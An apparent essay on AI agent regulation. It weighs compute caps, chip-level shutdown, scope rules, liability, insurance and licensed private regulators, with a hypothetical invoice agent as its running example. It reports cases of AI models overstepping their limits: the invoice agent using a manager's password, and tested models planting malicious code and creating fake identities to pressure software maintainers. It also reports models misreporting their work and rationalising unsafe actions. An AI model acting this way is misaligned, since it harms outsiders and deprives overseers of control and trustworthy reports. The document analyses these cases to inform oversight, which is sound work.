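| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A stricter safety case, which must cover control of the system and an off switch that nobody can remove |

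Aguirre (2025) would prohibit AI development above a cap on computing power until governments agreed internationally to lift the cap. In his chapter on enforcement, *How to not build AGI*, he writes that a prohibition needs a precise definition and practical ways to verify compliance, and he would reserve it mainly for preventing a runaway to superintelligence. Powerful general systems already exist and involve many grey areas, so he wants strong institutions to manage them.

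Much of the verification would take place in the chips. Phones already contain hardware that blocks software the maker hasn't approved, and Aguirre describes what similar features could do in AI chips. A chip could report its location, or connect only to chips on a permitted list, which would limit the size of a cluster. The authority could also license a set amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until new permission arrived. Officials could then shut down a model by not renewing its permission, which is more dependable than a stop command that somebody has to deliver.

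It isn't clear where the invoice agent belongs in this table. As the company has set it up, the agent is fairly autonomous but narrow. The model inside it is general and intelligent, and a customer can make it autonomous with a different harness. If officials classify the model, many ordinary business tools will fall into the strictest group. If they classify each finished agent, they'll have thousands to assess, and customers can move an agent into a stricter group by changing a setting. Either way, the controls don't address the forged bill well, because the danger came from the agent's access to a bank account, which isn't one of the three properties.

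Businesses will also object that they want all three properties together, since that is what lets a machine take over a whole job. Aguirre answers that systems lacking one of them, such as an expert assistant that leaves the acting to people, can provide most of the benefit. That is plausible for medicine and science, where somebody has to review the results anyway, but less so for processing invoices, where the saving comes from not having a person there. Under his proposal, society would give up some of that saving to avoid a much larger danger, so its appeal depends mostly on how likely one thinks the danger is.

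### Staying within authorised scope

A rule about conduct could have covered the forged bill directly. The company had authorised the agent to read invoices and prepare payments, but not to log in as somebody else. A rule that an agent must stay within its authorised scope doesn't have to list tasks, and neither do rules against deceiving the operator or ignoring an order to stop.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that in July models it was testing for hacking skills acted against real people outside the test (AISI, 2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm. It warned that harm may now come from capable agents acting "beyond their authorised scope" as well as from people who misuse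 them (Civil Service World, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*).

AISI then tested for this conduct by putting models in simulated hacking contests (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). The instructions named the networks a model was allowed to attack. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and in most scenarios the model began with notes on a long series of failed attempts. Other language models simulated the networks, websites and people, so the models being tested could not reach any real system. A language model wrote the 100 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one five times, with up to 200 turns per run.

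The testers were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. In a typical case, Astra found an open-source component that the target relied on, looked up its maintainer, and wrote the malicious code. It then created a false identity and asked the maintainer to accept the code, sometimes after offering harmless contributions to build trust. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

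The wording of the instructions made a large difference. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 in the ten scenarios that had most often led to them. Operators can easily add that sentence, and a regulator could require it. But 4 in 49 is still 8%, and with so few runs the true rate for those scenarios could plausibly be between about 2% and 20%.

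In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a particular action in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the software sent a standard message telling it to proceed using its best judgment. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. The invoice agent made the same mistake with the out-of-office reply. A duty to ask permission therefore has to specify who can give it, and the harness should treat silence or an automated reply as a refusal.

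These rates don't measure how often Astra would attack somebody in ordinary use. AISI designed the scenarios to provoke attacks and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block hacking, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. But some runs ended only because Astra couldn't get past a simulated CAPTCHA, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. The rise from one model to the next may also partly reflect greater skill, since a weaker model could start an attack and fail to finish it.

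The most difficult limitation is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and sometimes gave this as its reason for going ahead. The test overstates the danger if Astra would have behaved better in a situation it believed to be real. But Souly and colleagues doubt that the stated reason was always the true one. In one run, Astra claimed that a file's fingerprint must be fake because it had 63 characters, when it had 64. Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real. And a company can't control what an agent believes, so an agent that leaves its authorised scope whenever it thinks nothing is at stake is a poor choice.

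OpenAI's tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misconduct as Sol. Both sets of results may be right, because they come from different situations. Astra may stay within a boundary that resembles those in its training and still cross one after a day of failed attempts with open internet access. A regulator who accepted a single test, especially one the developer had written, could therefore certify the wrong model.

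A model's conduct can still decide whether its developer releases it. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it went ahead without asking and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later products.

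OpenAI thus measured conduct across tasks and acted on the result despite some disadvantage to itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a normal business decision, since users wouldn't have liked the model. That is encouraging where customers want what the regulator wants, as buyers of invoice agents do, but less so where disobedience is profitable, as with an agent that wins customers by ignoring other websites' rules. And because OpenAI compared the new model with the old one and made the decision itself, the episode doesn't establish what level of misconduct a legislature should prohibit.

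The law has dealt for centuries with the vagueness that critics complain about in such standards. Nobody writes down everything an employee may do, so she has the authority her employer gives her, plus whatever she reasonably needs for the job, and courts decide the doubtful cases. By the same rule, an AI agent told to "pay our suppliers" could telephone one about a bill but couldn't use the manager's password. For actions that are hard to undo or that affect outsiders, a stricter default makes sense, under which anything not listed needs a person's consent. That will be less convenient, but AISI's results suggest that a vague boundary would be worse.

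### Making somebody pay

Liability law can apply even when nobody foresaw the task. In the forged bill case, the company could sue the firm that sold it the agent, and that firm might blame the model's developer. A court would examine the agent's records and decide who should have prevented the loss.

The invoice company might recover little, because software contracts often limit what the seller has to pay. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, treats software as a product and makes producers liable for defects even if nobody was negligent. But it compensates private individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not businesses for lost money. Liability also doesn't help when harm goes unnoticed or can't be traced to an agent.

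A more serious problem is that some harms exceed the developer's total worth. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would remove a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. If it considers only money, it won't buy the safeguard.

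Compulsory insurance can correct part of this. If the law required $200 billion of cover, an insurer would have to charge at least $2 billion for a 1% risk. It would then be cheaper for the developer to buy the safeguard, provided the insurer charged less to developers who had it. Many countries already require the operators of nuclear plants to carry insurance, though governments bear much of the cost of the worst accidents. But insurers would have to estimate the risk from AI without the kind of accident records they have for cars. Some might refuse to sell cover at any price, which would amount to a ban.

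In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for a small harm if the conduct behind it could have caused a disaster. If a court found that the failure behind an £8,000 loss had carried a one-in-a-million chance of a £10 billion loss, it could add £10,000 to the award. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. However, the court would have to estimate that chance, and honest experts might differ by a factor of a thousand.

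### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) looks for a way around the government's lack of expertise. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which their proposal would affect. They think legislatures can't turn their aims into technical rules fast enough. If industry writes the rules instead, private companies make choices about values that should be left to voters.

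Under their proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods. A regulator could operate in many countries, with a licence from each.

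The firm that runs the invoice agent would sign up with a regulator that specialised in payments. Hadfield and Clark suggest that such a regulator might build its own AI tools and require automatic, regular sampling of a bank's transactions. It could sample the agent's payments in the same way, and would probably notice the forged bill sooner than a court would. But if the bill had been genuine, the agent's use of the password wouldn't have raised the rate of fraud, so a regulator that monitored only that rate would have missed the password use.

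Companies that choose their own regulator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government audit private regulators against the outcomes it requires and set rules to protect their integrity. A regulator whose clients did badly could lose its licence. That makes their scheme stronger than a body that answers only to its members. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards authority by early 2027, which risks being such a body.

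Judging a regulator by its results works well for forged bills, which are common enough to count every month, but badly for disasters that may happen once or never. A government can't wait for the accident figures before it withdraws a licence, so it would have to judge the regulator's methods. That requires technical expertise, and the reason for the scheme was that governments lack it.
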